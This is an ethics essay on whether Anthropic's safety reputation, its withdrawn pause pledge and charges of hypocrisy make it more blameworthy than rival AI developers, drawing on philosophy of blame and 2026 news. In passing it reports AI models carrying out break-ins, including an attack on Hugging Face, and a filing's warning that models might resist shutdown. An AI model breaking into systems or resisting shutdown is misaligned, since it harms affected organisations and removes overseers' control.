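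The excuse also doesn't fit the rest of Anthropic's case very well. Karnofsky says the poor prospects for regulation were already known and the rewrite was mainly meant to correct design flaws. That amounts to saying the promise was a mistake, but people have to keep many promises they regret. Some rivals had also followed Anthropic, at least in part. According to thezvi, Anthropic counts it as a success of the RSP that OpenAI and Google DeepMind developed their own frameworks, and OpenAI's still contained a duty to halt.

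Anthropic has a better argument if pausing alone would have made the world less safe. Scanlon's principle allows for a special justification, and avoiding a greater danger to everyone would surely qualify. But the argument depends on a prediction about how rivals and governments would react, made by a company with a great deal to lose from a pause. Even if the prediction is right, it justifies only the decision to withdraw the pledge. Anthropic would still owe something to people who had relied on its employees' assurances that the pledge was binding.

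### The duty not to endanger others

Companies have a duty not to expose millions of people to serious danger, whether or not they have promised anything. They owe it even to people who have never heard of a safety framework, and they can't remove it by amending one. If training a model without adequate security is reckless, it is reckless at xAI and DeepSeek as well as at Anthropic.

Suppose thieves steal the models of the two companies described at the start and use them in equally deadly attacks. The victims have the same complaint against both companies, and it would be absurd to tell them that the company that promised nothing had wronged them less. Unlike that company's employees, people who joined the other company because of its promise can also reasonably demand an explanation or compensation. Breaking the promise may seriously wrong someone who built a career on it. That wrong is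 still small beside the deaths, and it is no reason to go easier on the company that promised nothing.

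## Whether hypocrisy makes a developer more to blame

Critics who call Anthropic hypocritical are usually objecting to more than broken promises. Exame's *A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura* (2026) reports that the MisAnthropic Statement accuses the company of warning that AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. The accusation could be true even if Anthropic had kept every commitment. But if two companies take the same risk with other people's lives, the one that has talked about safety isn't obviously more to blame.

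### What counts as hypocrisy

Hypocrisy here means professing or demanding a standard without seriously trying to meet it. A smoker who tells his children not to smoke and has tried four times to quit is weak. A driver who supports speed limits but misreads a sign has made an honest mistake. A politician who announces that she no longer believes in a policy has changed her mind. None of them is a hypocrite in this sense, though people often call them hypocrites because their words and conduct don't match.

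The philosophers Roger Crisp and Christopher Cowton discussed several forms of hypocrisy in *Hypocrisy and Moral Seriousness* (1994), including pretending to be better than one is and blaming others for faults one shares. They concluded that hypocrites fail to take morality seriously. If so, a mismatch between what someone says and does is only a reason to look more closely at how hard they tried to do what they said.

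Anthropic's late round of tests in 2024 looks like an honest failure, because the company ran the tests and reported the delay itself. It openly changed its mind when it withdrew the pause pledge in February 2026. The months before that are harder to classify. If Anthropic's leaders had already decided never to pause, but let employees keep telling outsiders that the policy was binding, that would have been hypocrisy. The public evidence shows only that staff were debating a replacement.

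Outsiders can't observe effort, so they have to judge by what a company gives up. In autumn 2026 Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, listed nine actions that he thought fitted badly with Anthropic's image, including deals for $500 billion worth of computing power and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Amodei answered with a list of sacrifices Anthropic had made, which thezvi reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He said that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons block so much legitimate work that biologists joke about them, and that competitors advertise their own models as more permissive. Anthropic also had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but held them back from general release until June. Amodei thought the delay had probably used up much of a several-month lead.

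Thezvi accepts that these decisions were expensive, though he thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. Amodei also chose the examples himself. Even so, the decisions are hard to reconcile with the claim that Anthropic makes no serious effort on safety.

A narrower charge is more plausible. Anthropic has warned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their more capable successors. One of Calvin's items was that Claude now "leads" 26% of the company's AI development tasks. According to thezvi, Amodei replied that this item and three others were ordinary business and predated his call for the industry to slow down. That reply is weak for this item, because Anthropic itself regards this kind of work as unusually dangerous.

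It is also unclear whose sincerity counts. A safety researcher at Anthropic may sincerely support a policy that a sales manager regards as an obstacle. If the company then ignores the policy, it may look hypocritical even though no individual in it is. This makes little practical difference to outsiders, who have to deal with the company as a whole, but it is a reason to be cautious about inferring that the company's leaders are insincere.

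### Theories of what is wrong with hypocrisy

Most recent philosophical work on hypocrisy is about blaming other people. Suppose a colleague who is usually late for meetings gets angry with you for being late. You may well have been in the wrong, but you will probably feel that she is in no position to complain.

R. Jay Wallace explains this feeling in *Hypocrisy, Moral Address, and the Equal Standing of Persons* (2010). Blame is unpleasant, so everyone has an interest in avoiding it. In Wallace's view, someone who blames others commits herself to examining her own conduct too. Your colleague doesn't do this. She directs anger at you but spares herself for the same fault. This wrongs you by denying you equal standing, because she treats her interest in avoiding blame as more important than yours.

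Kyle Fritz and Daniel Miller give a similar but more exact account in *Hypocrisy and the Standing to Blame* (2018). Their hypocrite is disposed to blame others for violating a norm but not to blame herself, and has no good reason for the difference. They think the right to blame rests on the moral equality of persons. Her uneven disposition amounts to rejecting that equality, so she forfeits the right to blame others for violating that norm. She keeps the right for other norms, so your colleague could still blame you for stealing.

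Patrick Todd, in *A Unified Account of the Moral Standing to Blame* (2019), argues instead that the hypocrite lacks commitment to the value she appeals to. If your colleague really cared about punctuality, she would try harder to be on time. His account also explains why people object when someone condemns a wrong she helped bring about. A person who breaks a rule through weakness and regrets it may still be committed to the value behind the rule, so she could keep her standing to blame.

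These accounts can disagree about people who care deeply but judge themselves leniently. That may describe some of Anthropic's staff. According to a Washington Post article quoted in The Week's *Anthropic*, the company's employees genuinely think they "know what's best for the world". One former employee told the newspaper that many think Anthropic is acting responsibly when it acquires more power, because they believe they are building AI for everyone's benefit. If they would condemn a rival for seeking the same power, and have no good reason for the difference, then on Fritz and Miller's account they have lost the right to condemn it. Todd's account could let them keep that right because their commitment to safety is real.

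Daniela Dover's *The Walk and the Talk* (2019) challenges the common belief that people should not criticise others for wrongs they have committed themselves. She thinks the belief is attractive because people picture criticism as either a punishment or a lecture. Criticism can also be part of a conversation in which people work out together how to behave, and someone who shares a fault may have a lot to contribute to it. The political theorist Judith Shklar had made a related complaint in *Ordinary Vices* (1984), that it is easier to expose an opponent as a hypocrite than to show that his convictions are wrong.

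Whoever is right, these theories mostly leave open how bad the hypocrite's own act is. Your colleague's anger may wrong you, but it doesn't make her lateness worse. If she kept ten people waiting for twenty minutes, they lost as much time as they would have if she had never complained about anyone.

### A developer that criticises its rivals

Anthropic's strategy implies at least some criticism of other developers. According to The Week, Jasmine Sun wrote in the New York Times that Amodei seems convinced that humanity's survival depends on his company building superintelligence before "less responsible" competitors, such as OpenAI and the Chinese government.

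The break-ins by AI models in 2026 are a good test of whether Anthropic judges itself by the standard it applies to others. Calvin complained that the company, writing to Congress about the incidents involving Claude, had described them as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of the tests rather than as evidence that the model had bad goals. If Anthropic would not have accepted that explanation from OpenAI for the attack on Hugging Face, and no relevant difference between the cases justified the harsher judgement, Fritz and Miller would conclude that Anthropic had lost its right to blame OpenAI for such attacks.

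Anthropic later walked the letter back, and Amodei agreed that the company could have handled it better. He also told Calvin that something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size did not receive harsh criticism almost every day. A company that accepts blame for its mistakes is less likely to have the uneven disposition that Fritz and Miller describe. However, accepting criticism in general is easier than accepting it about a particular decision.

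A developer's criticism of a rival may be correct even if the developer has lost its standing to blame that rival. OpenAI could tell Anthropic to look at its own record, but it could not give Hugging Face the same answer, and a regulator could investigate the attack no matter who first complained about it. A warning that a rival's model can help make weapons is mainly a factual claim, so people should check it as they would any other, perhaps more carefully because it comes from a competitor.

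A developer can also ask for stricter laws even if its own record is flawed. When Amodei calls for rules that would block dangerous training at every company, including his own, he is asking for equal treatment. The charge of hypocrisy would apply if the rules contained exceptions that favoured Anthropic. Calvin made a similar complaint about a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. The bill would have overridden significant parts of state law, and he thought it set an enormously high bar for the federal government to block a model from Anthropic or any other developer.

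A developer that never criticises anyone can't lose its standing to criticise others in this way. Its only moral gain from staying silent is that it avoids one rather minor wrong.

### The argument from knowledge

People who cause harm can sometimes plead ignorance of the danger. A company that has spent years telling the public that its product could be catastrophic cannot use this excuse. This argument, unlike the theories of standing, is about blame for the dangerous act itself.

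Criminal law makes a similar distinction. Under the Model Penal Code, a template that has influenced the law of many American states, someone is reckless if he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk. He is only negligent if he was unaware of the risk but should have been aware of it. Killing someone recklessly is manslaughter, a more serious crime than negligent homicide.

The argument applies to several of Anthropic's rivals too. In 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei all signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 20%. Like Amodei, these men cannot claim they didn't know about the risk, even if safety plays a smaller part in how they sell their products.

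Amodei's view of the risk is not entirely clear. In September 2025 he said there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". A year later the journalist Anderson Cooper asked him whether he believed that AI could kill all humans. Nate Soares complains in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) that Amodei changed the subject to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had recently resigned from Anthropic. Amodei insisted that Anthropic had not been Coxon's main worry, which Coxon denied almost immediately. Amodei came closest to answering the question when he said that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high".

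He may have become more optimistic between the two remarks, or he may not consider 25% very high. Describing the danger differently to different audiences would be a serious fault, and closer to hypocrisy than anything in the history of the RSP, but two remarks a year apart do not show that he does this.

#### Dismissing a known risk

Meta can argue slightly more plausibly that it thought the danger was small. Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, told the BBC in 2023 that fears of AI threatening humanity were "preposterously ridiculous". But it would be strange if a company could escape blame just by dismissing a warning that its competitors took seriously.

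In *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), the philosopher Holly Smith discusses a doctor who gives a premature baby too much oxygen and blinds it. He does not know this is dangerous, but would have known if he had kept up with his medical journals. He is clearly to blame for not reading them. Smith asks whether he is also to blame for the injury, since he was doing what he thought best when he caused it.

Gideon Rosen argues in *Skepticism about Moral Responsibility* (2004) that ignorance excuses an act unless the person is to blame for being ignorant, and that this blame must go back to an earlier moment when they knowingly did wrong. The doctor may never have had such a moment. Perhaps he put the journals aside each week because he sincerely thought other things mattered more. Rosen concludes that people can rarely be confident that anyone is to blame.

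His conclusion is hard to accept when applied to AI developers. A philosophical tradition going back to P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) ties blame to the attitude people show towards others. An executive who never looks into whether his product could kill people, because he doesn't care, shows little more regard for them than one who looks into it and carries on, and the second executive at least found out what he was risking.

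Blame therefore depends largely on the reason for the ignorance. If a company skips a test for biological weapons because it fears the result would delay a release, it has chosen not to know, and it deserves roughly as much blame as a company that runs the test and ignores the result. A company whose experts examined the evidence carefully and reached the wrong conclusion deserves less. LeCun had thought about the question for years and gave reasons for his opinion, so he isn't a clear case of culpable ignorance, whatever one thinks of those reasons. After Meta signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, it could hardly claim that the question had never come up.

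#### Justification

A developer that knows the risks of its work cannot plead ignorance, but Anthropic instead argues that building powerful AI is justified. According to WPXI, Amodei argued in his November essay that democracies must not let authoritarian states build it first and that it can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

This defence works only if the company lowers the overall risk by joining. Suppose there is a 10% chance of catastrophe if only careless companies build powerful AI. If a careful company joins them and its methods spread, the chance might fall to 8%. Joining would then make everyone safer, even though the company would be knowingly helping to build something dangerous. But if joining also makes its rivals hurry, the chance could rise to 11%, and the company's good intentions would not justify that. Nobody knows which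 figure is closer to the truth.

Some critics reject this kind of calculation, pointing out that a person may not commit murder just because someone else would otherwise do it less humanely. Thezvi, in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, writes that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs "a damn good reason" to continue. The comparison with murder is imperfect because a developer doesn't intend to kill anyone and may think it is making deaths less likely. But it shows why the burden of proof should be on the developer.

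In the essay that thezvi was answering, the blogger Scott Alexander attacks the view that companies should stop building superintelligence even if their competitors carry on. As Alexander describes it, this view places the duty to stop on companies that take the danger seriously. Limiting the duty to them would oddly leave companies that dismiss the danger free to continue. It makes more sense to require a company to stop if it ought to know that it is taking an unjustifiable risk, whether or not it has admitted this.

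### Soares's argument for a greater duty

Soares is the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that opposes the race to superintelligence. He says he is not confident about what someone should do if they think they can build a lethal technology more safely than their competitors. But he argues that anyone who takes on that responsibility also takes on an "even greater responsibility" to do everything in their power to change the circumstances. He thinks Anthropic isn't behaving sensibly by the standards of its own leaders' worldview.

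The idea is persuasive because Anthropic's main justification is that circumstances leave it little choice. Someone who says he is in a race only because he cannot stop it should be trying very hard to stop it. If he isn't, he either has more choice than he admits or doesn't mind the race as much as he says. For a company with Anthropic's money and political contacts, trying hard would presumably mean using much of both to push for rules that bind everyone, and telling the public plainly how dangerous it thinks the technology is. Amodei fell short of that in his conversation with Cooper.

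Amodei can point to some efforts of this kind. He told Calvin that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of SB 53, California's AI safety law, than the one that passed. He had also called in June 2026 for the government to have the power to block model releases, and he said people had attacked the company intensely for it. This probably doesn't amount to "everything in your power", but almost nobody meets that standard in any job. A more realistic test might be whether the company puts as much effort into ending the race as would be needed if its account of the danger were correct.

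Soares says that leaders of AI companies in general believe they can race more safely than their competitors. The greater duty he describes comes from building superintelligence in dangerous conditions, so OpenAI and xAI have it too. Anthropic's defence depends more heavily than theirs on fulfilling that duty. If Anthropic stops trying to make the race safer, it loses its justification for taking part. It would then be as much to blame for the danger as a rival that never had such a justification, but no more.

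### Experiments on judging hypocrites

Many people judge hypocrites more harshly. Jillian Jordan, Roseanna Sommers, Paul Bloom and David Rand investigated why in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (2017), a series of five studies. They suspected that people dislike hypocrites because hypocrites give a false impression of how they behave. Listeners assume that someone who condemns cheating doesn't cheat.

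In the first study, 619 people read online about characters in situations such as a student cheating on a take-home exam or an athlete using performance-enhancing drugs. The researchers varied whether a character condemned the behaviour and whether readers were told how that character actually behaved. Condemnation made a character seem more trustworthy and likeable, but only when readers were not told this. In the second study, condemning a type of behaviour was a more convincing sign of good conduct than claiming not to engage in it.

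The researchers then compared hypocrites with liars. Participants read about people who did something wrong after either condemning it in others or falsely saying that they never did it themselves. Participants judged the hypocrites more negatively, even though the liars had said something plainly false.

The fourth study, the most relevant to AI developers, introduced "honest hypocrites", who condemned a behaviour but admitted that they sometimes engaged in it. Participants thought no worse of them than of people who did the same thing without condemning anyone. The fifth study found that admitting to an unrelated fault did not have this effect. The admission had to correct the false impression that the condemnation would otherwise have given.

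So most of the extra dislike in these studies came from the deception. If the same is true of companies, Anthropic could avoid much of that dislike by saying clearly how far its conduct falls short of what it recommends. Version 3.0 of the RSP does some of this by making separate recommendations for the industry, but it came too late for anyone who had already relied on the earlier pledge.

For *Corporate Hypocrisy* (2009), Tillmann Wagner, Richard Lutz and Barton Weitz told people about a company's statements on social responsibility and about conduct that contradicted them. People saw more hypocrisy when the statement came before the conduct than when it came after. Making such statements could leave a company worse off. In a further experiment, the researchers reduced the impression of hypocrisy by preparing people for the possibility that the company would sometimes fall short, a method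 they called inoculation.

Anthropic published its pause pledge more than two years before withdrawing it, and that order harmed companies the most in these experiments. It had warned that it might amend the policy, but much less prominently than it had made the pledge.

Both sets of experiments measured what people think of hypocrites, which may differ from what hypocrites deserve. Jordan and colleagues' participants also judged individuals in everyday situations, where nobody was in much danger. Someone who dislikes a hypocritical classmate more than an ordinary cheat might not care about the hypocrisy if both had endangered a city.

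### The Copenhagen interpretation of ethics

Defenders of Anthropic can reply that people are bad at judging those who try to help. The blogger Jai Dhyani named this mistake in *The Copenhagen Interpretation of Ethics* (2015), after a theory in quantum physics that, in its popular form, says that observing a particle changes it. In the moral version, anyone who observes or touches a problem is to blame for it, even if they make it slightly better, while people who ignore it escape criticism.

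In one of Dhyani's examples, New York City officials tested a programme to prevent homelessness by offering it to some families at random and tracking others who did not receive it. Critics were outraged that the city was treating families in trouble as experimental subjects. Far more families elsewhere were getting no help, and nobody was studying them or complaining on their behalf.

Something similar can happen to an AI developer that publishes worrying test results while a rival with equally dangerous models never looks.

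The objection covers only part of what Anthropic does, because the company also builds the models. New York's officials had not made anyone homeless in order to study them. Anthropic is more like a chemical company that does excellent research on pollution while running a large factory. It deserves credit for the research, and people can still blame it for the factory's pollution, but they should blame it no more than the owner of an identical factory who did no research.

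We also have good reason to expect more from some people who get involved. If a swimmer sets out to rescue someone, others on the beach may stay where they are, and the swimmer is then less free to turn back than he was to stay ashore. An AI developer might have a similar effect if legislators or safety researchers did less because they trusted it. The reason for blaming it would then be that its involvement had left people worse off, and anyone blaming it would have to show this.

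### Two developers with the same model

Imagine two developers, Beacon and Anvil, that train equally capable models. Both run the same tests and learn that their models could help someone make a biological weapon. Their experts put the chance of a deadly attack at 1% if they release the models now, and close to zero if they spend three months improving the filters. Both companies release immediately to avoid losing customers. Beacon has spent years describing itself as the responsible developer and criticising others for this sort of release. Anvil has never said anything about safety.

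| Account | Blame for the release itself | What else follows for Beacon |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | No difference | It wrongs the rivals it blames by exempting itself |
| Fritz and Miller | No difference | It loses the right to blame Anvil for such releases, unless it blames itself as readily |
| Todd | No difference | It loses that right if the release shows that it isn't committed to safety |
| Dover | No difference | Its criticism of Anvil may still be worth hearing |
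| Argument from knowledge | No difference, because both knew the risk | Nothing |
| Jordan and colleagues | Not measured | People will probably think worse of it for giving a false impression |

Beacon has misled people about what kind of company it is and been unfair to the rivals it criticised. That justifies trusting it less and perhaps demanding an apology. But these wrongs, like a broken promise, are small compared with the danger both companies created.

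Small changes to the case can matter more than Beacon's hypocrisy. Suppose Anvil skipped the tests because it was afraid of what they would show. It could truthfully say that it had not known the risk, but it would have no better excuse than Beacon. Or suppose Beacon spent two of the three months on its filters, cut the risk to 0.3%, and then gave in to pressure from investors. Beacon would still be the only one to have broken its own standard, since Anvil had none. But Beacon would have exposed people to less than a third of the danger, and anyone who blamed it more for the release would be punishing it for trying to reduce the risk.

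## How a safety reputation could legitimise the race

Beacon's reputation might do harm that a comparison of the two releases leaves out. People who see a company they trust training dangerous models may decide that such models are acceptable and stop objecting when Anvil trains them too. Critics say Anthropic has had this effect. If they are right, even a common standard should count Anthropic's reputation against it, because that reputation would add to the danger from every developer whether or not Anthropic had broken a promise.

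### The MisAnthropic Statement

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit in San Francisco, organised and published *The MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that it could "concentrate power and escape human control". They say the company uses "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public", has quietly weakened its pledges, and has lobbied for regulation that serves its own interests. The word "quietly" fits some earlier changes to Anthropic's safety policy better than the February 2026 rewrite, which the company announced and defended in public.

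The National counted at least 80 signatories at first, and CAIS claimed more than 1,000 within a week. They include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the economist Oliver Hart, the leaders of PauseAI and The Midas Project, and R. Jay Wallace, the philosopher who argues that hypocrites deny others equal standing. Some want faster AI progress. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, points out that the signatories include Guillaume Verdon, who used the name Beff Jezos when he founded effective accelerationism, a movement whose members want AI built as fast as possible. Dan Hendrycks, the executive director of CAIS, said that coalition members "disagree on almost everything" but all saw the danger of a company that identifies its own dominance with the greater good.

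This breadth makes the statement striking, but it is weak evidence on whether Anthropic's reputation legitimises the race. Verdon presumably does not think the race needs stopping. He may object to concentrated power, or to rules he expects to favour Anthropic. He and the head of PauseAI can both call Anthropic reckless while disagreeing about whether the public is too relaxed about AI or too frightened of it.

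According to its preamble, the statement names only Anthropic because the signatories think no other company in the race uses a reputation for safety for commercial and political gain. They do not claim that Anthropic's models are more dangerous than anyone else's. Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, who lead the Future of Life Institute, signed four months after the institute's index had given Anthropic the highest overall grade of nine companies. The two judgements are compatible, because the most careful developer can still be less safe than people think.

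Other critics go further and say that the reputation helps all developers. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US and signed the statement, is often asked why she attacks Anthropic when there are worse companies. In *Anthropic delenda est*, she answers that Anthropic does the same harm as the rest by trying to build superintelligence, and further harm by popularising the premature idea that someone can build it safely. The commentator Liron Shapira calls this "tractability washing", apparently meaning that Anthropic makes the safety problem look easier to solve than it is. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) quotes him as saying that if Anthropic is building AI, "that makes it okay for anybody to build AI".

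Anthropic could not answer Elmore's argument by keeping its promises, because a company that kept all its promises would deserve more trust and would presumably make the race look even more respectable. Someone who accepts her argument should want Anthropic to leave the race or campaign to end it, and has no particular reason to care whether it runs tests late or amends its policies.

### Replies

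Anthropic did not immediately respond when The National asked for comment. A week later, Amodei answered an Axios report that many people at the company expect humanity to hand some decisions over to superintelligent AI. Ya Libnan's version, *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), quotes him as saying that "we should never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans such as "human control and agency" without doing anything different in their products. The signatories make a similar accusation against him, that a company is profiting from a reassuring message its conduct doesn't support.

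Anthropic had defended its record more directly in September, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused it of gambling with people's lives. According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, the company said it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and pointed to its Responsible Scaling Policy. Elmore and Shapira could accept this claim without changing their minds. City AM also said the policy set out when to slow development. Anthropic had withdrawn its pledge to pause seven months earlier, so some of its reputation may rest on a promise it no longer makes.

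Critics who think the signatories are too cautious wrote a hostile reply. Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing* accuses groups such as CAIS and the Future of Life Institute of "attempting their own power grab" because they want governments to restrict AI research and computing. That accusation may be a reason to distrust the groups' proposals, but it is irrelevant to whether Anthropic's reputation makes the race more acceptable.

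### Staff

There is good evidence that a safety reputation attracts staff. Fortune (2026), comparing AI with the airline industry, argued that Anthropic's safety policy and public warnings appealed to engineers, safety researchers, business customers and investors. Drake Thomas's concession about recruitment also supports this.

The effect of a safety reputation on the race depends on what the people it attracts would otherwise have done. An engineer who chooses Anthropic over OpenAI moves from one competitor to another, but someone who thinks it is wrong to build superintelligence and makes an exception for a company that seems responsible adds a worker to the race. Suppose 100 researchers join Anthropic because of its reputation. Without it, 80 would have joined other frontier developers and 20 would have stayed out, so the race gains 20 people. If Anthropic's warnings also persuade 25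 people across the industry to resign or never apply, the race loses five people overall.

Some employees who took the warnings seriously have left. Joe Benton, who led a safety team at Anthropic, quit shortly before Coxon to inform the public from outside, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Report Exposes Severe AI Misuse* (2026). Mowshowitz, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, describes a growing group of employees who have resigned in protest from several companies, and credits Coxon with tipping opinion towards a slowdown. Coxon's post received nearly 150 million views. His audience would probably have been much smaller if he had never worked at Anthropic, so hiring worried people can also produce credible opponents of the race.

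#### The founders' years at OpenAI

Some critics say the problem began before Anthropic existed. They call its founders "moderate accelerationists", people who sped up AI and gave safety as their reason. At OpenAI, Amodei co-led the team that developed GPT-2 and GPT-3, the forerunners of ChatGPT, and Jared Kaplan led research into how models improve with more data and computing power. The journalist Karen Hao reports in *Empire of AI* (2025) that some colleagues preferred to scale up gradually, while Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips of a new supercomputer. He argued that OpenAI should build larger models as fast as possible but not release them immediately. His critics see this as a plan to get far enough ahead to have time for safety work.

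If Hao's account is right, concern for safety served as a reason to go faster, at least inside one company. The critics' further claim, that a product like ChatGPT would otherwise have arrived years later, is a guess. It has some support, since Google had invented the transformer, the design behind these models, but did not commit fully to them until ChatGPT appeared. However, Ilya Sutskever and Sam Altman also wanted bigger models, so OpenAI might well have built them without Amodei. In any case, OpenAI's work caused most of the acceleration, not its reputation for safety, because GPT-3 would have impressed Google just as much if nobody had thought its makers were careful.

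### Investors and the share prospectus

Anthropic's first large investment round raised $124 million in May 2021. Jaan Tallinn, who also funds work on reducing AI risks, led the round, and Dustin Moskovitz took part, according to Amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, a partisan newsletter hostile to AI safety campaigners. The founders' concern about safety presumably helped attract both men. However, well-known AI researchers seldom have trouble raising money, and venture capitalists would probably have funded the company if Tallinn and Moskovitz had not.

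The sums are now far larger. Mint reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its public offering, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* describes the company's S-1, the document an American company files before it sells shares to the public. In it, Anthropic wrote that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", that models might resist being shut down, and that successor models could arrive too quickly for it to test and safeguard them. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* notes that the company also told investors it takes a "different approach from that of a typical company".

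These warnings are weak evidence of candour. Jay Ritter, an expert on public offerings, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Mowshowitz (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026) criticises Anthropic for mentioning existential risk only briefly in a long filing and treating alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem.

The same filing supports the charge that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement while promoting it to investors. Mint reports that the company described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next. Mowshowitz considers this cycle the core of the business plan, and says Anthropic claims it will lose to rivals unless it achieves this. Tegmark told The National that Anthropic's leaders warn of extinction in public and boast about self-improvement to prospective investors in private. But much of that pitch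 is in the filing, which is public, so anyone could compare it with the warnings.

It is much less clear that investors bought the shares because they thought Anthropic was safe. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company listed Amodei's reputation among its risk factors, which is one clue that its reputation for safety has commercial value. But the company also warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Shareholders who mostly wanted growth could have read this as a reason to pay less.

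Timing may also explain some of the demand. Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* reports that in September Altman ruled out listing OpenAI in 2026, calling it "an ill-advised moment to go public" given safety concerns. That left Anthropic as the first company devoted entirely to AI to sell shares to the public. Some of the $81.3 billion may well have been new money for the race, but a reckless company that listed first might have raised much of it too.

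The jump in Anthropic's shares when Amodei announced the training delay on 30 November doesn't settle the matter either. Tech Trenches points out that MSCI, whose stock indexes many funds copy, was adding the shares to its global indexes that day, which forced those funds to buy. Investors may have approved of the delay, but any effect of their approval on the share price can't be separated from the effect of the forced buying.

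### Legislators

Anthropic has access to American legislators. In September it gave a small number of congressional offices the draft bill that Nathan Calvin criticised. Anthony Cimino, who leads its work with the federal government, said policymakers had wanted to see what the company's proposals might look like as law (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Under the draft, the Commerce Department could ask a federal court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards, citing an independent evaluator's assessment. Cimino said Congress should override state laws on AI safety only in exchange for a very strong federal standard, which Mowshowitz thought the draft did not provide.

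So at least a few offices take drafting help from Anthropic. Critics also need to show that legislators accepted weaker rules than they would otherwise have passed because they trusted the company. CAIS has accused Anthropic of trying to weaken bills in California and New York, though Amodei gives the opposite account of its work on California's law. Such lobbying would also be a reason to criticise any developer, whatever its reputation.

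Anthropic's warnings have caused more hostility than trust at the White House. In October 2025, David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, accused the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of pursuing a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti, who reported the accusation, thought Clark and Amodei were sincere. Trump has since dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX" designed to help China, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026).

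A safety reputation could influence which dangers legislators think about. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of extinction diverts attention from present dangers, such as the use of AI in war. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute has criticised Anthropic for focusing on possible catastrophes and neglecting its chatbots' everyday failures. If they are right, Anthropic could be making strict rules on catastrophic risk more likely and other useful rules less likely.

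### Safety organisations and their funding

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) argues in *AISN #86*, a newsletter published six days after the statement, that Anthropic enjoys a "halo effect" even among people who study AI risk for a living. CAIS writes that safety organisations have criticised the company relatively little, partly because they assume it is the most responsible developer. It also says that Anthropic's leadership built most of the field and is "roughly its sole funder", which makes people afraid of losing grants or jobs if they criticise the company.

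The financial ties are likely to grow. CAIS reports that Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their equity. At the listing price, the pledge is worth about $12 billion for each 1% of the company they own, far more than most charities in the field could ever spend.

"Roughly its sole funder" looks like an exaggeration, though. According to Amuse on X, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which is associated with Tallinn, recommended 2025 grants of over $2 million to the AI Futures Project, about $1.6 million to the AI Policy Institute and about $500,000 to Encode AI. Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic but is not one of its leaders. CAIS may be counting investors' gifts as Anthropic's, or including money the founders have promised but not yet given.

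These grants also didn't silence their recipients. Calvin, whose list of complaints Amodei answered, is Encode's general counsel. The newsletter Amuse on X draws the opposite conclusion to CAIS's. It points out that Calvin and the head of the AI Futures Project were among the first to spread Coxon's attack on Anthropic, and suggests that people with financial links to the company amplified the alarm. It admits that no document shows Tallinn directing a post. Payments alone can't show whether a funder bought silence, bought criticism, or funded people who already held their opinions.

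Hendrycks has said that some groups privately agreed with the statement but were afraid to sign it. This is the most direct evidence for the fear that CAIS describes, and it is plausible because anyone afraid to criticise a funder has good reason to stay anonymous. But because the groups are anonymous, outsiders cannot tell how many there were, or whether some simply wanted a polite excuse. Hendrycks is also defending a campaign he organised, and he has advised xAI, one of Anthropic's rivals. Other organisations may have declined because they disagreed with singling out one company, and outsiders cannot tell from the list which non-signers disagreed and which were afraid.

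### Warnings that may discredit the race

The case for Anthropic starts with its alarming statements about its own product. After Coxon resigned, his former colleague Evan Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". According to Olson's *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?*, Hubinger put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. Such statements seem unlikely to make the race look well managed. A warning from a company that sells AI may also persuade people who would ignore the same warning from a campaigner, because they don't expect a seller to frighten its customers.

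Airlines stopped advertising themselves as safe because the word made passengers think of crashes. Fortune's comparison with airlines suggests that Anthropic's talk of catastrophe may similarly make the wider public trust AI less, even if it wins over the engineers the company wants to hire.

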